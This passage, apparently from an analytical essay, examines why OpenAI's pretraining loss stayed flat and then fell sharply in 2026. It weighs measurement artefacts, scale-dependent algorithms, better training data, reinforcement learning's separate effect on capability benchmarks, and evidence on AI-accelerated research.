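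Estimates of OpenAI's compute support this account. According to Epoch AI, the company's leading model almost three years after GPT-4 had used only about twice GPT-4's training compute. The exception was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much as GPT-4. Its loss in OpenAI's record is similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, so the larger run did lower the loss. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people nevertheless found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025, and that its reception reinforced the view that scaling was finished. The loss of OpenAI's other models from that period stayed at GPT-4's level at least partly because the company hadn't made them much bigger.

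The delay also makes the total fall look less remarkable. The effective compute required for the fall from 0.913 to 0.761 depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code, which isn't public. With an exponent of 0.15, the fall took about 21 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and about 4,200 times if it is 0.7. Twelvefold growth every year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026 would have multiplied effective compute by about 9,000. The exponent comes from web text and may be wrong for code, but on these figures the loss at the end of the period is no lower than the older trend would predict. The fall stands out for its timing, because several years of improvement arrived within months.

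This explanation is incomplete. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given loss to a third each year, they alone should have removed over a third of the excess loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the measured loss barely moved. Perhaps OpenAI used the better algorithms to make models cheaper to run rather than to lower the loss. Or perhaps the loss fell by more than the measurements show.

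### Could the bend be an artefact?

Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but mentions two weaknesses in the data.

The first is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI may not have corrected for it. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that puts more text in each token raises the loss of an equally good model. If the new one needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.90 would become 0.95. That increase would offset about two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. But the tokenizer change would not produce a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

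OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small, which makes the average loss noisy by the square-root law. But every model was tested on the same files. If some of them happen to be unusually hard, they raise every model's loss, so much of the noise cancels when we compare models. This kind of noise is unlikely to explain a fall in loss that continues over several models.

A more serious worry is that the training data may have become more like the test data. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the mix. If a developer triples the code in its training text, the part of the loss due to limited code falls by about a quarter, assuming Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.28 applies to code alone. The model would then predict OpenAI's codebase much better but might not predict history texts any better. Newer training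 sets also contain more recent code, which may use the same libraries as the test files. Also recording loss on books or scientific papers would help distinguish a general improvement from a better match to the test.

Anthropic's loss curve is the closest thing we have to a second record. Techkoll reports that METR judged Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different datasets, so their loss values aren't comparable, but a quirk of OpenAI's tokenizer or test code wouldn't affect Anthropic's curve. The most likely explanation is that both companies had a mild speed-up, and a delay specific to OpenAI made its speed-up look larger.

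### Methods that help more at larger scale

Better training methods could account for some of that shared speed-up. Ord argued that such methods change only the constant in a scaling law. Whether he is right depends on how their benefit varies with compute.

Suppose that an old method gives an excess loss of AC^(−a) with compute C, and that a new method does as well as the old one would with kC^b times as much compute. The new method's excess loss is then

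$$A\left(k\,C^{1+b}\right)^{-a}=A\,k^{-a}\,C^{-a(1+b)}.$$

If b is zero, the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor k at every scale and the exponent stays at a, as Ord assumed. If b is positive, the reduction grows with compute and the exponent rises from a to a(1+b). Researchers call methods with a positive b scale-dependent.

The 2025 study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, summarised in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, measured this for the change from LSTMs, an older kind of language model, to transformers. An LSTM needed about 6 times the compute to match a transformer at 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times at 10¹⁷. This makes b about 0.33, so the transformer's exponent is about a third higher. If this pattern continues at modern scales, and halving the excess loss takes 90 times the compute with transformers, it would take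 about 410 times with LSTMs.

So Ord's claim is false for the transformer, but it seems closer to the truth for the many small refinements that followed. Multiplying the individual savings from a group of these changes predicted a 3.5-fold gain, but making them all at once gave only a 1.3-fold gain, which didn't grow much with scale. Two other advances depend on scale. Chinchilla's way of dividing compute is about as efficient as the earlier recipe of Kaplan and colleagues at 10²⁰ operations, and at least ten times as efficient for the largest models. For mixture-of-experts models, one study estimated a sevenfold saving at 10²² operations and another a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute.

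Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on whether compute is allowed to grow. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every eight months, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain each year. *On the Origin* gets a similar figure, a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, when it lets compute grow at its historical rate. When it holds compute at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it comes from the transformer. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas therefore came from a few old ideas that produced larger gains as compute grew.

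Compute and algorithmic progress are thus hard to separate. A scaling law fitted with one fixed method leaves out methods that help only at larger scale, so it can understate the eventual gains from more compute. And if compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this slowdown would be small in practice. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic gains every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between measurements. OpenAI's position in 2026 may have been different. After two years without a large increase in scale, it could apply all the methods it had developed during that time to much bigger runs, and any scale-dependent ones would have helped more than when it first tested them.

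### How much came from better data?

Classical theorems assume a fixed source of data, but developers keep replacing theirs. To measure how much this has mattered, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Loss on a fixed test would have favoured whichever training text most resembled the test, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

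At the largest budget, the newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent. Adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better text helped the 2019 recipe about as much as the 2025 one. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest came from scrapes of the whole internet, with a trained classifier choosing the text most likely to improve a model. Nobody could have used a theorem about the 2019 source to predict or rule out the 12-fold reduction in compute, because it came from replacing that source.

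Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so what they are trained on matters a great deal. A large model may learn more from a huge, mediocre dataset than from a carefully filtered one that has to be repeated dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. Patel and Han also point out that better recipes may have mattered less for saving compute than for making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory. Their experiments were too small to detect that contribution.

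If better data did drive most of the progress, it is uncertain whether that progress will continue. Developers can't improve a fixed stock of text indefinitely by selecting from it. Text written by models might extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test this.

### Loss and capability sped up at different times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up in 2024, around the time that companies began releasing reasoning models and putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Both changes came midway through the period when OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

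Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning also greatly raised the ECI scores of Anthropic's models and left their loss almost unchanged.

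Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that about half of recent progress in reasoning models that anyone can download does not show up in their pretraining loss. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose over time 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. If it also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a complete halt in pretraining progress would still leave scores growing at about half their usual rate.

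In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at that point. Techkoll summarises a possible explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered on 5 December. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Models can write as much as they need on the tests behind both indices, so an improvement in either skill raises the score. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mostly from better use of output tokens and more recent gains have come from better prediction, so the index could rise steadily even though the main source of improvement changed.

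The note is preliminary, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, but one earlier result fits it. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 speed-up in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, so models can benefit less from long, tool-assisted work. Epoch suggests a slightly different reason, that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on tasks of this kind.

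According to the Liberty Times, Pachocki writes that important new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below a loss of 0.8, and breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If loss alone were responsible, a 5% reduction would have been enough to get from the first to the second. But these models had also had more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, so we can't attribute their abilities to pretraining alone. GPT-4.5 also had a low loss but did not impress users. Pachocki expects further important advances between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which abilities they will bring. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

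### Is AI speeding up the research?

A faster fall in loss could also mean that AI systems have started to do much of the research themselves. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

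These figures describe capability at Anthropic, so we can't apply them directly to OpenAI's loss. But even a threefold speed-up is below METR's range of four to ten for that loss. According to the Liberty Times, Pachocki credits OpenAI's 2026 gains mainly to long-term research and computing resources, and only a smaller part to automation. AI assistance may therefore have contributed to the bend but is unlikely to be the main cause.

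Its role at Anthropic is in dispute as well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so the industry did not speed up twice to four times its original pace. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's could therefore be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

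That would be a one-off gain in speed, whereas AI assistance could keep growing as the assistants improve. The data on each company are sparse, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.
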